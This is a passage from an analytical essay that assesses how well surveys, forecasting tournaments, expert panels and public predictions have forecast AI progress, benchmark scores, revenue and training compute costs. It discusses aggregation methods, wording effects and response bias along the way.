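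Adamczewski tested how much each step matters. The organisers used gamma curves, which have only two adjustable parameters and so cannot generally pass through a respondent's three answers. Some fits were poor: one respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave it 99.98%. But replacing all the curves with ones that pass exactly through every answer barely changed the combined forecast, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

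How individual answers are combined can matter more. If five respondents give a milestone chances of 1%, 2%, 3%, 50% and 90% by some year, the mean is 29% and the median is 3%. Real answers about FAOL follow roughly this pattern for 2040 and 2060, with most near zero and a few very high. For 2080 and 2100, they form two clusters, one near zero and one near certainty.

Other ways of combining the answers fail on these data. Averaging years instead of probabilities is useless because the organisers coded answers of "never" as 100 million years. Some statisticians recommend the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. For forecasts of 0.1% and 10%, it gives 1%, while the ordinary mean gives about 5%. But a single answer of exactly 0% makes the result zero, and many respondents gave one.

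Adamczewski's preferred version takes medians and pools the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. The table compares it with the organisers' method.

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, mean of probabilities | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, mean of probabilities | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

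(The FAOL date of 2110 comes from Adamczewski's table. Grace and colleagues published 2116.)

Pooling causes most of the 26-year shift from 2047 to 2073, since the choice between mean and median has little effect on the 50% date of either milestone alone. At the 80% point, the pooled forecast is instead seven years earlier than the one for HLMI alone. Taking means pushes the 80% date for FAOL past the year 2800 because a minority of respondents think full automation is extremely remote. Taking medians removes their influence.

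None of this makes 2073 more accurate than 2047. Weighting the two questions equally is a convention, and Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement on the mean. He recommends reporting the 20% and 80% dates and the disagreement between experts, instead of a single year. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

He also checked which date other writers repeat. Of 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey, seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL. Six gave only the HLMI date, which is the earlier of the two, and one gave both. Seven articles are a small sample, but readers of this literature mostly see the earlier date.

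### Questions about extreme risks

AI Impacts also randomises its questions about catastrophe, and the answers show smaller inconsistencies. In 2023, one group gave a median probability of 5% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Another group gave a median of 10% that this would happen because humans could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more likely, but naming a cause may make it easier to imagine. The 2022 edition had the same pair of medians.

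Some changes of wording had no measurable effect, so sensitivity to wording has to be measured separately for each question. When Grace and colleagues added reducing bias in AI models to a list of examples of safety research, respondents were no more or less inclined to prioritize such research.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a far larger effect in a 2023 report on a tournament about existential risks. It asked college graduates to estimate the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, and it worded the question in different ways. One version first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". According to Grace and colleagues, the answers to the different versions were nearly six orders of magnitude apart. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between a 5% risk and a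 risk of 1 in 20 million.

The lower answers are consistent with anchoring on the low example odds, but the experiment does not establish it, because the version with examples also changed the response format. A percentage box encourages whole numbers, and expressing a chance of one in a million requires typing 0.0001. The "1 in X" format makes tiny chances easier to write. The examples may also have taught people what very small probabilities mean, which would be learning rather than anchoring. A test of anchoring would keep the format fixed and vary only the examples, say 1 in 300 for one group and 1 in 300,000 for another.

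AI Impacts doubts that the result undermines its own survey. Its *FAQ*, which defends the survey's methods, points out that a respondent who believed the chance was 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would enter 0% or 1%, and would be unlikely to enter 5%. Researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI have presumably encountered other small probabilities, yet their risk estimates are similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. The organisers also know of no replication of the effect.

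The first argument assumes that respondents have a definite number in mind and then translate it into the format. If they form a number only when asked, the format may influence it, and the argument is much weaker. Still, AI researchers work with probabilities more than most graduates do, and nobody has shown that the format would shift their answers by anything like six orders of magnitude. Whether the lower answers are better is a separate question. The result is only suggestive for dates, because a forecast of years has a narrower plausible range than a forecast of a tiny probability, so a format has less room to move it.

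### What the expert panel was asked

There was also a dispute over how the Forecasting Research Institute reported a question from another of its surveys, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys the same experts about AI. Panelists were given several scenarios of AI progress and asked what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each one most closely matched the world. The average answer for the "rapid" scenario was 23%. The institute first reported this predicted share as the probability of the scenario.

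Critics, including a forum user called titotal, objected that the experts had predicted their colleagues' future opinions. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute accepted the criticism and changed both the report and its forum post. The revised wording is that the average expert thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario.

The share of a panel expected to choose "rapid" in 2030 can differ greatly from the probability of rapid progress. Some experts might be sure that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", because a minority always reads events that way, yet give the scenario almost no chance. Others might think rapid progress has a 23% chance and that the panel would be unanimous if it happened. Both groups would answer 23%. If panels tend to split whatever happens, an unlikely scenario's expected vote share will be higher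 than its probability.

The rapid scenario could be the "closest" to reality even if several of the developments it describes had not happened. Reading the 23% as the chance that all of them happen would therefore make the experts' forecasts look earlier than they were. Correcting this misreading does not show whether the experts themselves tend to forecast too early or too late.

The panel's answers to more direct questions also vary widely. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved problems in mathematics) by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less. When answers differ this much, the median can depend heavily on who is on the panel.

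### Whose predictions get written down

Before large surveys existed, most evidence about AI forecasts came from public statements. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed an archive of these statements and extracted 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some from as early as the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away, and the experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts.

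An archive like this can mislead even if it contains every published statement. A researcher who expects human-level AI in twenty years has a reason to write about it, while one who expects it in two centuries will probably write about something else. Editors may also be less interested in the later date. Early dates are therefore more common in print than among researchers.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular claim, sometimes called the Maes–Garreau law, that people predict exciting technologies will arrive just before the end of their own lives because they hope to benefit from them. If this were true, older people should predict shorter waits, and predicted dates should cluster near the end of each predictor's life expectancy. Armstrong and Sotala found no such pattern. The fact that many predictions fall within the predictor's lifetime is weak evidence for the claim, because any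 date in the next forty years does so for a thirty-year-old.

Researchers' choice of field seems more likely to matter. AI Impacts compared researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems with broad human-level abilities, with other AI researchers. The AGI researchers expected human-level AI sooner. The earliest predictions in the two groups were about five years apart, and the latest were sixty or more years apart. People who think AGI is close have more reason to spend a career on it, so the field attracts people who expect it early.

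AI Impacts' 2015 review of the accuracy of AI predictions estimated that voluntary public statements give median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do, and that drawing on groups selected for expecting AI early shifts the median by around two decades. This suggests that the choice of group affects the median more than whether people volunteered their predictions. Both estimates are judgements based on small, old datasets, and they should not be used to adjust a forecast made today.

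Differences between groups, like differences between question wordings, don't prove error. The AGI researchers may have expected AI sooner because they understood it better. Their dates are biased only if AI arrives later than they predicted, and in recent years most scored forecasts have underestimated progress.

Statements from selected individuals are still common. An article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, describes interviews that the non-profit Palisade Research filmed with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview, and that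 members of safety teams are over-represented. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median answer to a comparable question was 10% and the mean was 18%.

### Who answers the surveys

Surveys reduce volunteer bias by inviting everyone on a list, but most of those invited do not reply. In 2023 the response rate was 15%. In 2024, according to Portfolio, the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 responses, a rate of 10%. After they removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

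If 15% of a population answers a survey, the true median could be almost anywhere, depending on the views of the other 85%. Putting limits on the possible bias therefore requires evidence about the people who did not answer, including whether their reasons for not answering were related to their views on AI.

AI Impacts replies that a 15% response rate is normal for such a survey. An analysis of 199 online surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of about 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. Another recent survey of AI researchers had a 4% response rate. The organisers therefore don't seem to have done a poor job, but the sample could still be biased even if the response rate is typical.

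The organisers have more useful evidence on who responds. Their invitation described the topic vaguely, as "the future of AI progress", and offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question in 2023 reached the end, so few people can have quit after learning what the survey was about. The organisers also looked up details of people who had not replied, and Grace and colleagues report in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates.

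The available figures allow an estimate of how much one group's low response rate shifted the average date. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Restoring the missing 16% of this group would move the average date earlier by about 1.8 years (0.16 × 11) if the group made up nearly all of the invitees, and by less than a year if it made up under half. This correction is small and makes the forecast earlier, while critics usually suspect that correcting for who responds would make it later.

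A common suspicion is that people worried about AI are more likely to answer these surveys. AI Impacts thinks this is probably true of safety researchers but that there are too few of them to matter much. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Even if all of them gave earlier dates than everyone else, removing them would move the median to the date that is now at the 55th percentile. AI Impacts also found that respondents who had thought little or not at all about the subject gave the same median risk of extinction or disempowerment as the whole sample, 5%.

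The organisers' reply, including that last check, is mostly about risk and less about enthusiasm. A researcher who finds AI progress exciting may be more willing to spend 15 minutes predicting it than one who thinks such predictions are worthless, and data on gender or where people took their first degree would not reveal this difference. To test for it, AI Impacts suggests paying a random group much more than $50, so that reluctant people also take part, and seeing whether the answers change.

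The list of invitees can also distort the result, whatever the response rate. The organisers of the 2024 edition think their list probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at the venues used to compile it. Portfolio reports that the median expert on the LEAP panel expects much less progress than the heads of those companies do, and that the public expected less than the experts in 71% of the panel's forecasts. If company researchers share some of their employers' expectations, including them in proportion to their numbers would give earlier dates. If enthusiasts answer more often, they would also make the dates earlier, which is the direction in which critics already suspect the survey leans. The two distortions would therefore work against each other, but nobody has measured either well enough to say which is larger.

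## Forecasts of AI abilities that can now be scored

Surveys with randomised wording can show that two forecasts conflict, but only outcomes can show which one was wrong. Since 2021, researchers have asked forecasters to predict how well AI would do on particular tests by particular dates, and many of those dates have passed. AI usually did better than the forecasters expected. How strongly this suggests bias depends on which forecasts have come due so far and how many of the errors are independent of each other.

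### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) between June and October 2022. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 89 experts took part. The organisers rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then joined a group made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, and everyone debated and forecast again.

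By mid-2025 the organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities participants gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concern benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). The fourth concerns gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

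| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' about a 1 in 500 chance. But all four depend on language models getting better at reasoning, so a forecaster could have believed that they would happen together or not at all. The implied chance of all four could then have been as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which was 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts. The superforecasters did badly under either assumption, but the experts could have been sound forecasters who happened to see one fairly unlikely development.

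Participants in the same tournament expected too much progress in green technology, which is good evidence that they were not generally reluctant to expect technological progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The median superforecaster's prediction was 32 times too high, and the median expert's was 60 times too high.

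Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their advantage on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency of experts to expect a lot of progress in their own field. Over all 38 questions, experts answering within their field were about as accurate as superforecasters.

Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and one extending the current trend. The organisers attribute this partly to the questions, many of which were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The no-change rule is very unlikely to have done well on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose steeply, so its good overall result doesn't support using it to forecast AI.

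Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat trend extrapolation. Combining forecasts removes scatter, which may explain the large improvement. However, most participants underestimated AI, and taking the median cannot remove an error that most of the group shares.

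### Steinhardt's contest

A year before the XPT, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts through the forecasting platform Hypermind of the best AI scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. He reported in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) that the first results on two of the benchmarks were far above what most forecasters had thought plausible. On MMLU, one of the two, the forecast was 57% and the best model scored 68%. Steinhardt and the experts he had talked to had also expected lower scores. The results on the other two benchmarks, which test image and video recognition, were unusual but within the range forecasters had thought plausible.

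Hypermind's interface may explain part of the miss on MMLU. In a comment under *AI Forecasting One Year In*, a participant recalled that the interface limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. The participant saw a 40% chance that their 90% range would have included the MMLU result without that limit. For MATH, where the result was 50.3%, they thought even a wider range would very likely have been too low.

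Sarma and colleagues report that in the contest's second year, machine-learning researchers had become better calibrated, while superforecasters still underestimated progress. Much of the data behind this result also underlies the XPT's results, so the two are not separate findings about superforecasters. The superforecasters whom Steinhardt scored in 2023 were XPT participants, and his two main benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, were also in the XPT.

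### The expert panel's forecasts for 2026

The expert panel LEAP began in June 2025 and has asked its members about newer and harder tests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that members spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys. The superforecasters on the panel earned that label mainly on geopolitical questions, so their record is weak evidence of how well they forecast AI.

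In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared the panel's forecasts with what had happened by that October. Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, and is on the panel himself. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. Most of the panel expected less. AI solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

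Todd forecast that AI would score 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, by the end of 2026, well above the panel's average forecast. He gives the actual score at the end of 2025 as 53%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33% for GPT-5.2 on one set of the problems. Both scores beat his forecast a year early, though the size of his error depends on which score is used.

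The panel came closer on METR's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median end-of-2026 forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. After that, the experts' forecast could be right only if progress almost stopped for the rest of the year.

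Todd adds two measures of AI use. Most panelists expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. But most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

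He concludes that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Of his own formal forecasts, three were within his stated ranges and two were much too low. An unbiased forecaster who missed twice would have a 50% chance of missing in the same direction both times, so the case for a bias rests on the panel's forecasts, not his own. By spring 2026 the order of the groups was also less clear, because superforecasters gave a slightly longer time horizon than experts and an earlier median date for AGI (2047 against 2050).

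AI progress in mathematics surprised nearly all forecasters. In the December 2024 AI Impacts survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to one of these problems, though mathematicians may need years to validate it. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. If the proof fails, this will no longer count as a forecasting error, but the FrontierMath error will remain.

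### A survey that was mostly right

Forecasters in an online survey by the website AI Digest came much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. RE-Bench, in the table below, is a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert baseline.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
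|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

Most of the 421 respondents came to the survey through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half expected HLMI by 2030. They are an unusual group, but their beliefs about HLMI do not seem to explain their accuracy. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to predict higher scores but were no more accurate overall than those who expected it later.

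The FrontierMath results are hard to reconcile with any fixed bias in AI forecasting. Respondents to the AI Digest survey correctly predicted 40% for the end of 2025. Todd made his forecast several months later and for a date a year further off, yet he predicted 32%, which was still above most of LEAP. One difference is that the AI Digest survey showed people a current score, which its organisers raised from 2% to 24% when OpenAI's o3 model came out. Anyone who started from 24% needed to predict only a moderate rise to reach 40%. Forecasts for the same benchmark can therefore differ a great deal depending on who is asked and what they know about the latest models.

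### Company leaders and AI 2027

Todd found that company leaders were the only group whose dates were mostly too early, and then only slightly. He suggests that a reader would have done pretty well by expecting whatever they promised in six months to arrive in six to 18 months.

Forecasters did worse in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which grades well-known public predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five of the 11 predictions it follows, and four of those had missed their dates. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic that AI would write 90% of code by then. AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was of the olympiad gold medal.

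The site chooses the "loudest" predictions, which are probably bolder than what the same people usually say. It also scores each one only as a hit or a miss, so a prediction that comes true eight months late counts the same as one that is decades off. Still, in both sources leaders' dates are too early, whereas almost everybody else's have been too late. The planning fallacy may be one reason, since leaders are forecasting their own companies' work. Leaders may also be announcing targets or trying to attract investors, and nobody has separated these causes.

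*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and then improve very quickly, is the best-known detailed forecast of rapid progress. Its publisher, the AI Futures Project, compared the scenario with events and found that progress had been 70 to 90% as fast as forecast, according to figures Todd quotes. At that pace, a development forecast for 12 months after publication would take 13 to 17 months. Revenue was higher than forecast. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

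*AI 2027* described the course of events that its writers thought most likely, and their median dates were later. Progress at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace therefore does not mean that it was biased towards early dates. As with project estimates, a sound "most likely" date can easily prove too early. The grading also covers only the scenario's opening stretch, before AI systems transform the economy, so good marks are weak evidence about what follows.

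### The 2016 survey and the problem of scoring early

In mid-2023 the blogger Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 32 narrower milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey of researchers. By his count, their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. AI wrote a passable high-school history essay in 2023, as they had predicted, but it had not yet beaten the best human players at the video game Angry Birds, which they had expected in 2020.

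The list also shows how scoring early can create a bias, because the milestones that AI reaches early are the first to enter the record. AI had reached 11 of the 32 milestones by the time of Alexander's grading. The mean signed error for those 11 was +2.1 years, meaning that the forecast dates were too late on average. Another five milestones, including Angry Birds and folding laundry, were overdue. Counting each of those five forecasts as too early by the time that had already passed lowers the mean for all 16 to +0.8 years. The final mean may be lower still, since an overdue milestone's error keeps growing until AI reaches it.

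Scoring only the forecasts whose dates have passed does not solve the problem. Nine of the milestones in the 2016 survey had median dates before 2023, and AI reached only one of them, winning at poker, by its date. If the medians were sound, we would expect AI to have reached four or five on time. But if forecasts are noisy, the earliest dates on a list will include a disproportionate share of those that are too early by chance. The survey's forecasts can therefore look too late or too early, depending on which ones are scored.

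Alexander's comparison with the 2022 edition is even more lopsided, partly for this reason. Nine milestones came earlier than the 2022 respondents expected and none came later, but none could have, because the earliest median date in that edition was 2024 and he was writing in 2023. His stronger evidence is that respondents had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving so early. If the respondents' ranges were well calibrated, one would expect at most about three such cases among the 32 milestones. However, five of the nine came from a single product, ChatGPT, which OpenAI released three months after the survey ended.

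Contests like Steinhardt's avoid this selection because forecasters predict the score on a date fixed in advance. In the XPT's olympiad question, forecasters predicted the year AI would win gold, so the organisers could score it in 2025 only because AI had won gold by then. Excluding this question leaves three AI outcomes and raises the average probability given to them to 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. These averages are still low, so early resolution does not fully explain the XPT's results.

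Setting a fixed date does not help if people grade the forecasts early, because the best score on a benchmark can rise but not fall. A forecast for December can be proved too low in April, but it cannot be proved too high until the end of the year. In his October tally, Todd counts the FrontierMath forecasts as misses, but he cannot yet score his prediction that leading AI companies would earn $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, which he says may be too high. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has the same limitation, because its author graded ten predictions for that year five months early. The forecast for the 50% time horizon was already clearly too low by March, but a prediction that AI could not get a paper into a top mathematics journal was more ambiguous.

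### Possible causes

The time horizon keeps doubling, so forecasts of it should show exponential growth bias. The spring 2026 LEAP survey allows a rough test, because the panel forecast both the length of the horizon at the end of 2026 and the year in which the 80% horizon would reach 8 hours. The first row of the table starts from the 1.5-hour horizon of 20 April and doubles it every seven months, as the 50% horizon did from 2019 to 2025. The second row adds about one hour each year, which is the gain over the past year on the same trend.

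| Forecast | End of 2026 | Year it reaches 8 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours | 2027 |
| Straight line | 2.2 hours | 2032 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

All three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 are well above the straight line, so simple exponential growth bias does not fit them. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts almost exactly match the older trend. Over the longer period, the experts look more cautious. Their date is about three years later than that trend implies, and the public's is later than even the straight line implies. Perhaps many of them expected growth to slow. Asking for a year instead of an amount may also have changed the answers, as changes of format did in the AI Impacts surveys.

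The direct air capture forecasts are also evidence against exponential growth bias as a general explanation, because participants expected this small technology to grow quickly and it did not.

Todd attributes much of his error to uncertainty about the trend. AI progress sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster pace would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the faster and slower trends. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours fits this account. Forecasting between two plausible trends was reasonable at the time, although it meant missing whichever one continued. Uncertainty about the trend cannot explain why XPT participants gave such low probabilities in 2022, before progress sped up.

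Todd also thinks he misread percentages. Near the bottom of the scale, progress from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as progress from 10% to 20%, because the odds of solving a problem roughly double each time:

odds = p / (1 − p), where p is the share of problems solved.

Someone who thinks in percentage points would expect a model that has just gone from 2% to 4% to need years to reach 40%. How well this explanation fits FrontierMath depends on which score is used for the end of 2024. If it was 2%, the odds grew about 34-fold in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would bring the score to 96% by the end of the year, close to the 94% reached by September. If it was o3's 24%, the odds only about doubled in 2025, and the same growth in 2026 would give 60%. Thinking in odds therefore helps, but a forecaster would also have needed a good idea of how fast the odds were growing to expect 94% by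 September.

Outdated information is a better-supported explanation for the low revenue forecast. The AI Digest survey gave respondents a starting revenue of $4.7 billion, which used an August 2024 figure for OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of that year. The median forecast of $16 billion was 3.4 times the starting figure. If respondents had applied the same multiple to the correct figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, and the signed log error would have shrunk from −0.28 to −0.14. About half of the error on a logarithmic scale could therefore come from the outdated starting figure, and the rest from revenue growing 4.8-fold in a year rather than 3.4-fold.

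Alexander found the same thing in a cruder form in the 2022 survey. Respondents predicted that AI would be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had already beaten a champion of that event in 2019. They may have been unsure what the question meant, since it asked about something that had already happened. But they predicted similar waits of four to ten years for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached three months after the survey.

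### Benchmark scores and real research work

AI companies also work hard to raise scores on particular tests, and Epoch AI notes that some of their employees have the job of improving results on SWE-bench Verified. A forecaster could therefore correctly judge how fast AI is becoming useful and still underestimate its test scores. Revenue also grew faster than expected, which suggests that forecasters underestimated usefulness too, although customers can pay for a tool that needs a lot of supervision.

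In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks have diverged widely from real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google published on how often AI succeeds at their own staff's tasks. At Google, models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes. For OpenAI, he calculates 16 minutes after raising the company's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six hours, or 41 times the Google figure, and roughly nine hours, or 33 times the OpenAI figure. By this measure, the task lengths forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario are more than 100 times too long.

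Part of this gap comes from how task length is defined. METR uses the time that a generally skilled programmer would need, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. If the whole factor of ten applied, gaps of 33 and 41 times would shrink to about three and four. The benchmark-based lengths are also estimates. Analysts double the time horizon for about every five points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. But extrapolation cannot explain the whole gap, because the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR measured for the Mythos preview in spring is already about 12 times the adjusted OpenAI figure.

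The growth rate matters more than the gap for forecasting dates. A gap of 33 times is only about five doublings, so if performance on real work doubled every seven months, it would reach today's benchmark-based level in about three years. Naam argues that it will take longer, because the success of OpenAI's models on internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. This is the more serious part of his case, but it has the least data, covering only a few months at one company. The data may also understate progress, because researchers choose which tasks they give to AI and may hand over harder tasks of the same length as models improve.

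His evidence is compatible with the finding that forecasters underestimated benchmark scores, because it concerns how well those scores predict abilities that matter. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the original AI Futures model relied on such a prediction when it used METR's time horizon to estimate when an AI system would replace a company's human programmers. A forecaster can underestimate every benchmark score and still predict automated research too early, if a given score turns out to require much less ability than the forecaster assumed.

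## Forecasts of how much compute would be used

Some forecasts of training compute have been too high and others too low. Compared with what developers seem to have spent on their largest training runs, a researcher's 2020 forecast was far too high and a group of superforecasters' 2022 forecast was far too low. Developers rarely publish what a run cost, so most figures for actual spending are outsiders' estimates, and the same forecast can look too high or too low depending on which runs one counts.

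### Spending on the largest training run

The median superforecaster in the XPT predicted that developers would have spent $35 million on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, and the median expert predicted $60 million. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' predictions with those of Ajeya Cotra, who in 2020 modelled when the compute needed for economically transformative AI would become affordable. Cotra expected the most expensive run to cost $1 billion by 2025. She also thought it "quite likely" that a single run would have cost at least $20 million by the end of 2020 and at least $80 million by the end of 2021.

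The XPT forecasts can be compared with the outcome of *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023), a question on the public forecasting website Metaculus. Metaculus settled on $178 million for the question's first date, which was probably the end of 2023, since the question opened in June of that year. The most expensive run by the end of 2024 cannot have cost less, so $178 million is a minimum if the estimate is right. Other published estimates of runs from this period are similar, at about $192 million for Google's Gemini Ultra and $170 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model.

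Cotra's forecast for 2025 needs a rougher calculation. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, the largest training run in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its cost depends on how much computation a dollar buys. XPT superforecasters expected 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2024, while Cotra's revised figure for 2025 was 3.8 × 10¹⁸, partly because large companies pay less than the retail price. At these prices, the run would have cost $714 million and $132 million respectively.

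| Forecast | Amount | Compared with | Signed log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, end of 2020 | $20 million | $4.6 million (GPT-3) | +0.64 |
| Cotra, end of 2021 | $80 million | about $10 million (XPT teams' figure for recent runs) | +0.90 |
| Cotra, 2025 | $1 billion | $132 million to $714 million (Grok 4) | +0.88 to +0.15 |
| XPT superforecasters, end of 2024 | $35 million | at least $178 million | −0.71 or lower |
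| XPT experts, end of 2024 | $60 million | at least $178 million | −0.47 or lower |

On these figures, Cotra's forecasts were too high for all three dates. The three errors largely share one cause, because all her forecasts assumed rapid growth in spending. Her conservative alternative for 2025, $300 million, is near the middle of the range for Grok 4. In 2022 she wrote that a market downturn had made a billion-dollar run by 2025 a little less likely.

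Cotra might also have been less wrong than she appears in the table. She expected the most expensive runs to stay unpublished and thought they might cost two to eight times as much as the known ones. If such runs existed, her figure for 2020 would be about right and her figure for 2021 just possible. However, OpenAI, the leading developer, trained GPT-4 in 2022, and published estimates of its cost range from $43 million to $79 million. It is therefore hard to believe that anyone had secretly spent $80 million on a model the year before.

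### Why the XPT forecasts were so low

The XPT teams wrote down their reasons, which Hadshar quotes at length. Several teams thought that training costs had stayed at around $10 million for some years. Others pointed to cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or argued that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models. One team suspected that researchers had been "showing off" with their recent spending. It also thought that developers might later build systems from many small parts, so total spending could grow while each experiment stayed cheap.

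Some teams also expected a shortage of text. DeepMind had recently shown with its Chinchilla model that developers had been making models too large for the amount of training data they used. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 cost about $50 million to train in August 2022, two months before the XPT closed. The superforecasters' forecast for the end of 2024 was therefore probably already too low when they submitted it, though they had no way of knowing this.

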